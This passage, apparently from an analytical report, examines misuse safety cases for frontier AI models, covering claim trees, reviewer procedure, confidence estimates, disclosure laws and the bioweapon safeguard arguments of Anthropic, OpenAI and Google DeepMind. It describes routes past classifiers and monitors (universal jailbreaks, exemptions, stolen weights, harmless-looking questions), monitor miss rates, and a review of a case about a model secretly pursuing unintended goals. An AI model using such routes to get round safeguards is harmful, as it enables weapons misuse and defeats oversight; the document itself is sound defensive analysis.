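Developers can use the simulation to set the deadlines. The time to notice a failure, decide what to do and fix it has to be shorter than the time the risk takes to reach T. In the worked example with T at 1,500, the risk takes about 80 days to get there. If the developer needs 30 days to notice, five to decide and ten to retrain a classifier, it finishes on day 45. If it instead needs 60 days to build a new defence, it finishes on day 95, which is too late. The developer could therefore commit to restricting access if it has no working fix 30 days after deciding to act. With T at 1,000, the risk would reach T before the developer noticed the failure, so no deadline for the fix could prevent that.

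The triggers in the next table are invented, but each one relates to something the safety case assumes.

| Measurement | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a public universal jailbreak | More than 3 in any 30 | Switch to stricter classifiers and accept more false alarms |
| Bounty jailbreaks that offline monitoring flags | Fewer than 80% | Assume slower detection and recalculate the risk |
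| Black-market price of a universal jailbreak | Below $30,000 | Buy it, fix it and review the bounty |
| Time since deciding to act on a jailbreak | 30 days without a working fix | Restrict access |
| Forecast risk if the safeguards failed today | Above T within the grace period | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict access now |

A trigger based on a small sample can be unreliable. Suppose the developer checks its monitor against ten bounty jailbreaks, and the trigger is fewer than eight detections. A monitor that catches 90% of jailbreaks in the long run would still set off a false alarm about 7% of the time. One that catches only 60% would flag eight or more about one time in six, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was working. If bounties turn up few jailbreaks, the developer can enlarge the sample by planting test jailbreaks in its own traffic.

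## Writing the argument down and reviewing it

By this stage the developer has test results, expert estimates, a risk calculation and a set of promises about what it will do if the safeguards fail. It still has to show that these together support its claim that the model's expected harm stays below T. Clymer and colleagues use a tree of claims, so that a reviewer can trace the conclusion back to its support.

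### The claim tree

The top claim, C0, is that the guarded model does not add risk above T within some class of harm. Three claims support it. C1 is that there are no other routes to the harm, C2 is that the risk stays below T while the safeguards and policies hold, and C3 is that the safeguards stay in place. The table lists the claims that rest directly on evidence or reasoning, with Y as the pathway to harm that the developer has chosen to test.

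| Claim | Support offered | Only expert assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The model can push risk above T only through pathway Y | Experts interpret the capability tests | Yes |
| C2.1: The developer corrects failures within a month | Its own written policies | No |
| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what attackers following Y would ask | Experts' judgement | Yes |
| C2.2.1.3: The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the released ones | Only the frequency of fixes differs, and experts judge that this is cautious | Partly |
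| C2.2.1.4: Testers are more able than novices, with similar resources and good incentives | Credentials, pay, no shares in the company, and limits on training against their attacks | No |
| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in tests as it will after release | Reasons why hidden goals or tampered training data are unlikely to matter | Partly |
| C2.2.2: The time added for bans is cautious | A separate red team, with experts allowing for illegal methods | Partly |
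| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate today's risk | Experts judge its assumptions and inputs | Yes |
| C2.2.4: The simulation does not understate the risk after a sudden failure | Experts judge its assumptions | Yes |
| C2.3: The risk forecast for a month ahead is below T | "This follows from the definition of the risk threshold" | No |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | The developer's policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Partly |

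Four of the 11 claims rest on expert assessment alone. These claims cover whether the red team tested the right requests and whether the calculation correctly converted the red team's hours into an estimate of harm. A careful red-team exercise can't make up for a mistake in either.

Expert assessment is evidence, and for some claims it is the best available. But a reviewer needs to know how many experts took part, how much they disagreed, and how accurately they predicted the results of earlier trials. Without these details, "experts agree" could mean that 20 specialists independently reached similar estimates or that three employees discussed the question informally.

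### A reviewer's procedure

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by reviewers outside Google DeepMind to assess a safety case the company had published. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. This risk differs from misuse, but most of the review method carries over.

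The six reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for supporting evidence. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it. They also worked out their own routes to harm, so they wouldn't consider only those Google DeepMind had thought of.

For a misuse safety case, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask whether the conclusion would follow if every claim were true. In the full version of the tree, C1 rules out only other pathways that could push risk above T by themselves. If pathway Y adds 0.6T and the others together add 0.6T, C1 and C2 can both be true while the total is 1.2T. The full version of C1 also doesn't mention novices, although the evidence under C2 is about novices. An expert team following pathway Y would therefore fall outside the evidence. The wording in the paper's summary avoids both problems.
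2. Look for claims without support. C2.3 can't follow from a definition, because whether the forecast is below T depends on the forecast. The numbering also skips C2.2.1.1, so a reviewer would have to ask whether a claim is missing. In the Google DeepMind case, the six reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They offered a counterexample, the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.
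3. Compare the tested system with the released one. This includes the model version, classifier settings, cloud platforms and exempt customers. The six reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
4. Find out who gains from a release. The tree excludes testers who own shares, but it contains no similar evidence about the experts, whose judgements support more of the argument. A contractor who earns most of their income from one developer may also hesitate to delay its product.
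5. Check whether the tests trained the defence. The developer in the example trains on the red team's attacks only when it fixes a jailbreak. This exception matters for repeat tests. If testers find 20 jailbreaks and the developer trains its classifiers on all 20, blocking them the next time says little about the 21st. The reviewer should compare the dates of training and testing, and ask for results from testers who are new to the system.
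6. Change the uncertain inputs, separately and together. In the earlier worked example, the uplift was 748 expected deaths a year. Raising either the number of attempts or the deaths per attack by 20% gives 898, which is still below a T of 1,000. Raising both gives 1,077.

The reviewer can then write a counter-case, the strongest argument that the model is not safe enough to release. For example, a small group might privately buy a jailbreak that offline monitoring misses, and use it for three months before anyone reports it. The developer would have to explain which evidence makes this unlikely. The six reviewers wrote three counter-cases, one of which argued that tests of a model aren't enough without evidence about how the company works.

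A single round of their review took about four person-months, with little help from Google DeepMind. A developer would want a much faster answer before a release, and the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Nobody can review the whole argument that often. The safety case could instead specify how long it remains valid and which changes require a new review, such as a stronger model or a new group of customers who use the model without classifiers.

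### How much confidence the whole argument deserves

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each.

If the doubts are connected, the chance that all ten claims are true can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, even though the confidence in each claim is unchanged. It is 95% if all ten would fail for the same reason. It falls to 50% if no two claims could be false at once, because the ten 5% doubts then add up.

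*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of calculation to part of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. That part has seven uncertain components and supports a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days.

Multiplying illustrative confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for the seven components gave about 17%. Adding up the doubts gave more than 100%, which leaves no confidence at all. To reach 95% for this small part of the case, each component would need about 99.3% under either method. Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence, but subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the doubts are related. This makes it the safer method when that relationship is unknown,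 even though its result quickly falls to zero.

Both methods penalise thoroughness. If a developer replaces one claim held at 95% with five, each more precise and held at 98%, the product falls to about 90%, even though the argument may have improved. Barrett and colleagues note that users can adjust the result by hand to compensate, but this adds another subjective judgement. A regulator therefore couldn't rank two companies' safety cases by their confidence scores, because the company that wrote out more of its assumptions might score lower.

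More complex methods, such as Bayesian networks, can represent claims that depend on each other, but they also require estimates of those dependencies. Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models to simulate a panel of experts. Other people could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. But repeating it would not show that the estimates were right, and the simulated cyber experts described earlier sometimes gave much lower estimates than human experts did.

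The risk could be below T even if one of the argument's claims is false, so the chance that the risk is below T can be higher than the chance that the argument is sound. Suppose a reviewer thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and that the risk would still have an 80% chance of being below T if it isn't. The total chance that the risk is below T is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. But the safety case provides no support for the 80%, so the developer can't use it to make up for a weak argument.

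A better remedy is to support a doubtful claim with more than one source of evidence. The developer could compare the experts' request set with the questions novices asked in an uplift trial. As with layers of safeguards, this helps only if the sources have different weaknesses. If the same experts wrote the request set and designed the trial, they may have overlooked the same part of the pathway both times.

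The developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. It might be only 70% confident that the risk is below 1,000 expected deaths a year, but 95% confident that it is below 5,000. Decision-makers should see both claims with their confidence levels, because a confidence level means little without the claim it refers to.

The six reviewers graded the evidence in words rather than numbers because numerical estimates would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. For each result, they asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on Google DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked stealth ability in real use.

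A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work if the same testers quickly broke an older system.

Numerical confidence estimates seem more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for deciding whether to release the model. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, settling one doubt would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling another would raise it only to 20%. They recommend also considering how likely a doubt is to be correct, how hard it is to investigate, and how much of the system the developer would have to change.

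### Who reviews

Internal reviewers can see the most evidence, but they work for a company that wants to release its product. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies against practices in other high-risk industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may have better oversight than they describe.

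The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards before and after release. It has also published a template of questions for developers about their safeguards, which makes their answers easier for outsiders to compare. The institute and its US counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Clymer and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models of the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

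Tests like this give independent evidence about the safeguards, but a good result would not confirm the developer's estimates of how many people attempt attacks or how long they keep trying. A government body may know more than a company about real attackers, so its review of those estimates could also be very useful.

Private organisations also review developers' arguments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers do share confidential material, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

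A developer that chooses which reviews to publish can make a weak safety case look strong. Suppose each outside reviewer has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a flawed case. A developer that commissions three independent reviews then has a 66% chance of getting at least one approval, and it can leave any rejections unpublished. Announcing each review before it begins would prevent this, since readers would notice if the result never appeared.

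The methods themselves have also received little formal scrutiny. Feakins lists the example by Clymer and colleagues among safety-case documents and research, and reports that none of the cited work on alignment safety cases had been formally peer reviewed.

### What redaction costs the reader

Developers have good reasons to withhold parts of a misuse safety case. The test requests describe steps toward building a weapon, and some are too dangerous even for the red team to see. A list of what the classifiers cover would also show attackers the gaps. Other details would mainly help competitors.

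Redactions tend to affect the claims that readers most need to check. For example, the claim that the test requests are representative rests only on expert assessment, and the requests are secret, so public readers can't judge whether something important is missing.

Readers also can't distinguish withheld evidence from evidence that doesn't exist. The six reviewers found no detailed hazard analysis in Google DeepMind's published case, but they couldn't tell whether the company had one. They recommend that developers say when they have restricted evidence, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers.

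Much of the information a reader needs isn't dangerous. A developer could publish the number of experts and the range of their estimates, the testers' hours and pay, the dates of the tests, and every known difference between the tested and released systems. It could also give the reason for each redaction. Withholding the miss rate of offline monitoring, for example, might stop attackers from learning that they are unlikely to get caught, or it might spare the company embarrassment. An outside reviewer who has seen the figure could confirm which reason applies.

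Publication also exposes a company to criticism that more secretive competitors avoid. The six reviewers acknowledge that their paper could discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and they praise Google DeepMind for making the review possible. Requiring every developer to publish would remove the disadvantage of being candid.

### Legal duties to document and audit

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

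California's law has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Public.Law). They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part (ZwillGen). They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

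New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper (2026), all three states require published frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments for state officials. But only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These begin in 2028 for large developers. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. Illinois also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously within the company, which could reveal problems that redactions hide from the public.

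These state duties centre on frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a framework, a company-wide policy, from a safety case, which assesses a particular system. A developer could use a safety case to show that it followed its framework, but it would still have to choose T itself. The Illinois General Assembly's definition of catastrophic risk includes no acceptable yearly probability. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through specified kinds of incident.

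The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its framework without deciding whether its request set was representative or its risk estimate was sound. A vague framework is also easier to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development.

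## Biological and chemical weapons: the published arguments

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a redacted report arguing that the model's new protections against biological weapons were good enough. Anthropic later called the report a "proto-Risk Report". It has most of the parts of a misuse safety case: a standard to meet, a threat model, test results and a conclusion. It concerns real safeguards on a widely used product, unlike the hypothetical example by Clymer and colleagues, so later events have tested some of its assumptions.

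### What the safeguards had to achieve

Anthropic's policy required measures "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help people obtain and use these weapons, and then put significant obstacles in the way. It set no numerical limit on the risk because it thought nobody could yet estimate the expected harm with confidence.

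Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, either as covering every route to harm, however unlikely, or as requiring safeguards that never fail. It rejected both readings, partly because its policy also called for monitoring and quick fixes, which make sense only if some attacks are expected to succeed. It said that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and that the goal was to change that.

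"Significant obstacles" is a fairly weak requirement. In the earlier worked example, a one-off delay of 50 hours is a real obstacle, but it removes only 12% of the uplift. The policy's criterion for red-teaming was stricter. It required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer should judge the evidence against both criteria.

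Anthropic assumes in its threat model that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It based this on conversations with biosecurity specialists, including people at the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio. The specialists described the work as requiring a lot of knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often held up by one or more difficult steps. Anthropic kept the details secret to avoid encouraging attempts, so the public has to take the assumption largely on trust.

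### Seven routes to sustained help

Anthropic considered seven ways in which an attacker might still get enough help.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought it rare or unlikely |
|---|---|
| 1. Use a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, few people have reason to look, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly |
| 2. Find a private one | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty participants, hobbyists and other red teamers did |
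| 3. Get a private one from someone else | The seller would have to hide it from Anthropic but still reach the attacker, who would risk detection by buying it |
| 4. Exploit a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers, sets security requirements and looks for leaked login keys |
| 5. Steal the model's weights | Security measures make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
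| 6. Use a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available | Besides the difficulty of the theft, the copy would have to spread without Anthropic noticing and getting it shut down |
| 7. Ask harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block such attempts |

Anthropic considered the first route by far the most important, and most of its evidence concerns that route. Its reason for the seventh route describes what the classifiers are meant to do, but the report includes no test of whether they do it.

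Several unlikely routes can also pose a larger risk together than any one does alone. If each of the last six independently had a 3% chance of giving some attacker sustained help in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 17%. Anthropic assessed the routes separately and gave no figure for any of the six, so a reader can't tell whether their combined risk is small.

### The automated tests

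Before the release, Anthropic ran the new classifiers on several fixed sets of prompts. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer.

| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 jailbreak versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
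| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty, tried on the earlier classifiers | 93.1% |
| The same attacks, tried on the release candidate | 98.3% |

WMDP and the virology test both leave out some of the most dangerous material, so the classifiers' lower block rates on them are unsurprising. The classifiers blocked all the material in the internal trial, which was much closer to the threat. One would hope to see this pattern from a narrowly targeted classifier.

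The last two rows matter most to the argument because they connect the new classifiers to the human red-teaming of older ones. The old system had withstood thousands of hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The new system missed 1.7% of the attacks that had extracted at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives, while the old system missed 6.9%. Anthropic could therefore argue that the new system was at least as robust as the old one.

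But the attacks came from people working against an early version of the classifiers, and nobody had adapted the attacks to the release candidate. The new system could block 98.3% of these recordings and still have a weakness that a skilled person would find in a day. The block rate also depends heavily on the test set. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Comparing this figure with the 99.7% would be a poor way to judge which system was stronger.

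The human red-teaming has other limits besides the differences between the tested and released classifiers described earlier. Anthropic warned that attackers might need answers to easier questions than the ones tested, and that jailbreakers would improve with practice. In early 2025, few models had classifiers of this kind, so even skilled jailbreakers had little practice against them.

The public challenge also concerned chemical weapons, which the released classifiers did not yet cover, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for those classifiers.

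### One open day in five to ten

The conclusion depends on the earlier estimate that a highly effective public universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 12-week project, an attacker could therefore use one on up to about 8 to 17 days, getting roughly 25 to 50 answers at three a day. Even for a project this short, the estimate alone doesn't rule out success. For the argument to hold, the attacker must also need help on particular days, or the jailbreaks must make the answers much worse.

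The spacing of open days matters as much as their number. The table compares two invented patterns, each with one open day in ten on average. It assumes that each pattern repeats regularly and that 12-week projects start at random times.

| Pattern | Projects with at least one open day | Projects with three continuous weeks of help |
|---|---|---|
| Open for one day in every ten | 100% | 0% |
| Open for 30 days in every 300 | 38% | 24% |

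Frequent short openings and month-long ones help different attackers, but Anthropic's estimate treats the two patterns as equally safe. Frequent short openings are worse when an attacker can prepare 40 questions and ask them all at once, because the attacker needs only one open day and every project will include one. An attacker who needs steady help gets nothing from single days but could finish a large part of the work during a month-long opening.

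Many attackers would probably fall between these extremes, since laboratory work fails in unexpected ways and each failure raises new questions. Suppose a project has eight stages and the attacker needs one session with the model before each. If one day in ten is open, each wait would average four and a half days, for a total of 36 days. This would lengthen a 12-week project by about 40%, a serious delay that still wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

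Anthropic thought that people with months to spend would benefit far more from ongoing advice than from one short interaction. This seems plausible, but the report includes no experiment that tests it. Researchers could have two groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, one with access to a model every day and the other with access to the same model one day in ten. If the second group did nearly as well, the availability estimate would offer little reassurance.

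The share of open days is roughly the number of jailbreaks that appear per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. If fixes take five days and the public discovers a new jailbreak every 50 days, the model is open 10% of the time. If fixes take 30 days, Anthropic can stay at 10% only if new jailbreaks appear no more than once every 300 days. A developer therefore needs evidence about how often jailbreaks are discovered and how quickly it can fix them.

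### The first Risk Report

Anthropic revisited its estimate in February 2026, in the first of the regular Risk Reports that its revised policy requires. It had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since launching the classifiers in May 2025. Its threat-intelligence contractors had found none in private forums or markets either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the right ones.

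This suggests that the original estimate of public availability was cautious. But bounty participants and outside red teams had found jailbreaks privately, and these took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. If one had become public, it might have stayed usable for weeks. The record therefore supports Anthropic's assumption about discovery but weakens the case for its assumption about repair.

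The February argument kept the same outline, with several changes in the details:

- Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough. The case against the second and third routes therefore relied more on other people finding the same weakness.
- For the second route, Anthropic now called it "plausible" that an attacker would find a private jailbreak. It argued that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones may also stop some unknown ones.
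- The number of people exempt from the classifiers had become substantial. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. US government users with security clearances could also use models without classifiers on isolated networks. Anthropic called misuse of exemptions unlikely "though not implausible", and expected to grant more.
- The list of routes had grown to eight, but Anthropic redacted the new one completely.

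The bounty had averaged more than 100 active participants a month, so the absence of public jailbreaks is more informative than it would be if nobody were looking. But participants worked on eight fixed biology questions, so the results depend on how well those questions represent what an attacker would ask.

The February report also describes an earlier two-day trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average. Those with unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times for its stronger protections. Opus 4 fell short, and every plan made with it contained critical failures, but Anthropic applied the protections anyway because other tests were more worrying.

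Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. It already applied the stronger protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, so it reserved the expensive trial for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible way to decide which protections to apply, but it leaves the safety case with an old estimate of how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. A stronger model would need better safeguards to keep the remaining risk the same.

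Chemical weapons get much less attention. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller chemical attacks to cause damage on the scale of a pandemic, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. It left radiological and nuclear weapons out of this analysis because access to materials limits those projects more than knowledge does. These arguments concern how large the harm would be and how hard it would be to cause, so they provide little evidence of how well the safeguards would protect against a chemical attack.

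Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from existing kinds of weapon was "very low but not negligible". It thought this would also hold if every developer had similar models and practices.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The February report missed a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the blocking classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

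A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The seven routes don't include this one. An attacker who got such a job would not have needed a jailbreak, stolen weights or a trusted customer's exemption. The model was open to these 50,000 people every day, so the estimate of one day in five to ten didn't apply to them. In the claim tree by Clymer and colleagues, the failure belongs under C3, the claim that safeguards stay in place.

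The checks Anthropic described in February would have had trouble finding the problem on the feedback platforms. Anthropic regularly sent identical prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. This can detect a fault on a platform included in these tests, but Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk.

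After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

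This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, and Anthropic noted that most of the conversations were short. It is weaker evidence that nobody misused the model. The search could have missed an attacker who asked harmless-looking questions, and the 30 sampled conversations were too few to rule out a rare attacker posing as a red teamer. If 1% of the red-teaming conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 74% of the time.

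In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a login key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this through a tip from outside the company and blocked this access the same day.

Anthropic then revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and said that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. Webull reports that the August ratings for existing and novel weapons were also "low", with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that these terms have no strict definitions. Readers therefore know that Anthropic's risk estimate rose, but not whether it rose by a factor of two or a hundred.

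The revision is still a reason to publish such reports. Without a public rating from February, Anthropic would have had nothing to correct, and outsiders would have had less reason to question its list of routes.

### Stronger models and better-equipped attackers

As the models improved, it became harder to argue that they might not be dangerous without safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models "potentially" met the threshold for helping people make existing kinds of weapon. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos Preview, describes that threshold as "likely crossed". Anthropic still kept the same risk rating at that point, so its argument depended more on the safeguards.

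The May 2025 argument concerned people with a basic scientific education. When Anthropic updated the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, it also cited sophisticated attackers who can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and state weapons programmes that a frontier model could speed up. Such attackers may need fewer answers than a novice and may know which harmless-looking questions to ask. This makes the assumption that an attacker needs dozens of answers less useful and the seventh route more important.

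Fable 5 launched with a very broad classifier, partly in response to such attackers. It blocked a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless, so a dangerous request had to look much less like biology to get through. The August update narrowed this margin.

When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Legitimate users still get an answer, but an attacker may get one too. The safety case must therefore show both that attackers can't reach Fable 5's own biology skills and that what they get from Opus 5 is acceptable. This resembles the comparison with a weaker model in the example by Clymer and colleagues, except that Opus 5 might itself need safeguards.

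There is some evidence of attempted biological misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes it among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Associated Press story published by WDBO describes attempts at "research that could have led to biological weapons". Only one of the published cases, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities, concerned a Fable or Mythos model. This could mean that those models' safeguards and access limits worked, or that misuse of them went undetected. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so their number can't be used to estimate attempts per year.

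### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI took the same step two months after Anthropic. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability. OpenAI called this a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the High level at giving people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework describes three claims a safeguard argument can make about malicious users: they can't get the dangerous help because the model resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, or access is limited to trustworthy people.

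For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combined refusal training with a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the answer contains prohibited help. OpenAI also reviews and bans accounts. The design resembles Anthropic's classifiers, but OpenAI's argument relies more on catching users who seek prohibited help.

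The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's own refusals, although OpenAI's monitor still flagged the answers. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing the problem, and that anyone developing such a jailbreak in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account.

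This is a good argument about the person who develops a jailbreak, because trial and error leaves traces. It is much weaker for someone who copies a finished jailbreak that no layer detects. OpenAI therefore needs the same evidence as Anthropic about how often jailbreaks spread and how quickly it fixes them. To support the claim about monitoring, it also needs a detection rate for users who try to hide, including those who spread their attempts over many accounts.

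For later models, some of the public evidence comes from outsiders. FAR.AI, for example, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than about $14,000. This result supports the first of OpenAI's three kinds of claim where attackers have modest budgets, but it does not test bans or the vetting of institutions that get special access for biology research.

### Google DeepMind's argument

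Google DeepMind has relied more on the limits of what its models can do. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and took precautions in case the model had crossed the full threshold. In November 2025, it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed that threshold. It found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally nothing novel or complete enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources.

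This is mainly an inability argument, even though Google also has safeguards. If it is right, a jailbreak matters much less, because the model wouldn't add enough harm even without safeguards. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost under $300, less than a hundredth of what a novice with $30,000 could spend. That estimate doesn't by itself refute an inability argument, but it leaves little else to rely on if the capability tests are wrong.

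Anthropic and Google draw different conclusions from similar kinds of evidence. Anthropic has been unable to rule out dangerous capability in its strongest models since May 2025, while Google ruled it out for a model released six months later. Google's model may have been less useful for weapons work, or Google may require more evidence of danger before it counts its threshold as crossed, because that threshold refers to added harm "at severe scale". Testing both companies' models without safeguards in the same uplift trial would help distinguish these explanations.

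### The three arguments compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attacker | People with basic technical training; more recently also well-resourced groups | People with basic relevant training | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Capability threshold | Significant help with weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Meaningful help with creating known threats | Enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
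| Baseline | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Main evidence | Red-teaming, block rates, and the record of public jailbreaks | Red-teaming, monitoring and account enforcement | Capability tests, with safeguards as a further layer |
| Outside testing | Bounty participants, biosecurity specialists, FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute, bounty participants, FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI |

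OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline differ less than their dates suggest. Few people could have used a language model for serious biology in 2021, so OpenAI's baseline is close to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline includes early chatbots, but these probably gave little help with laboratory work. The different dates are therefore unlikely to explain why the companies reach different conclusions.

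The outside testing in the table mostly measures how hard the safeguards are to break or how much the models know, and is not a review of the whole argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research, which is separate from the report's argument about weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but, as thezvi notes, did not request one for the August report. An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted report could have asked which groups used the models without classifiers, and whether the list of routes included all of those groups.

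## Cyberattacks: the arguments for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

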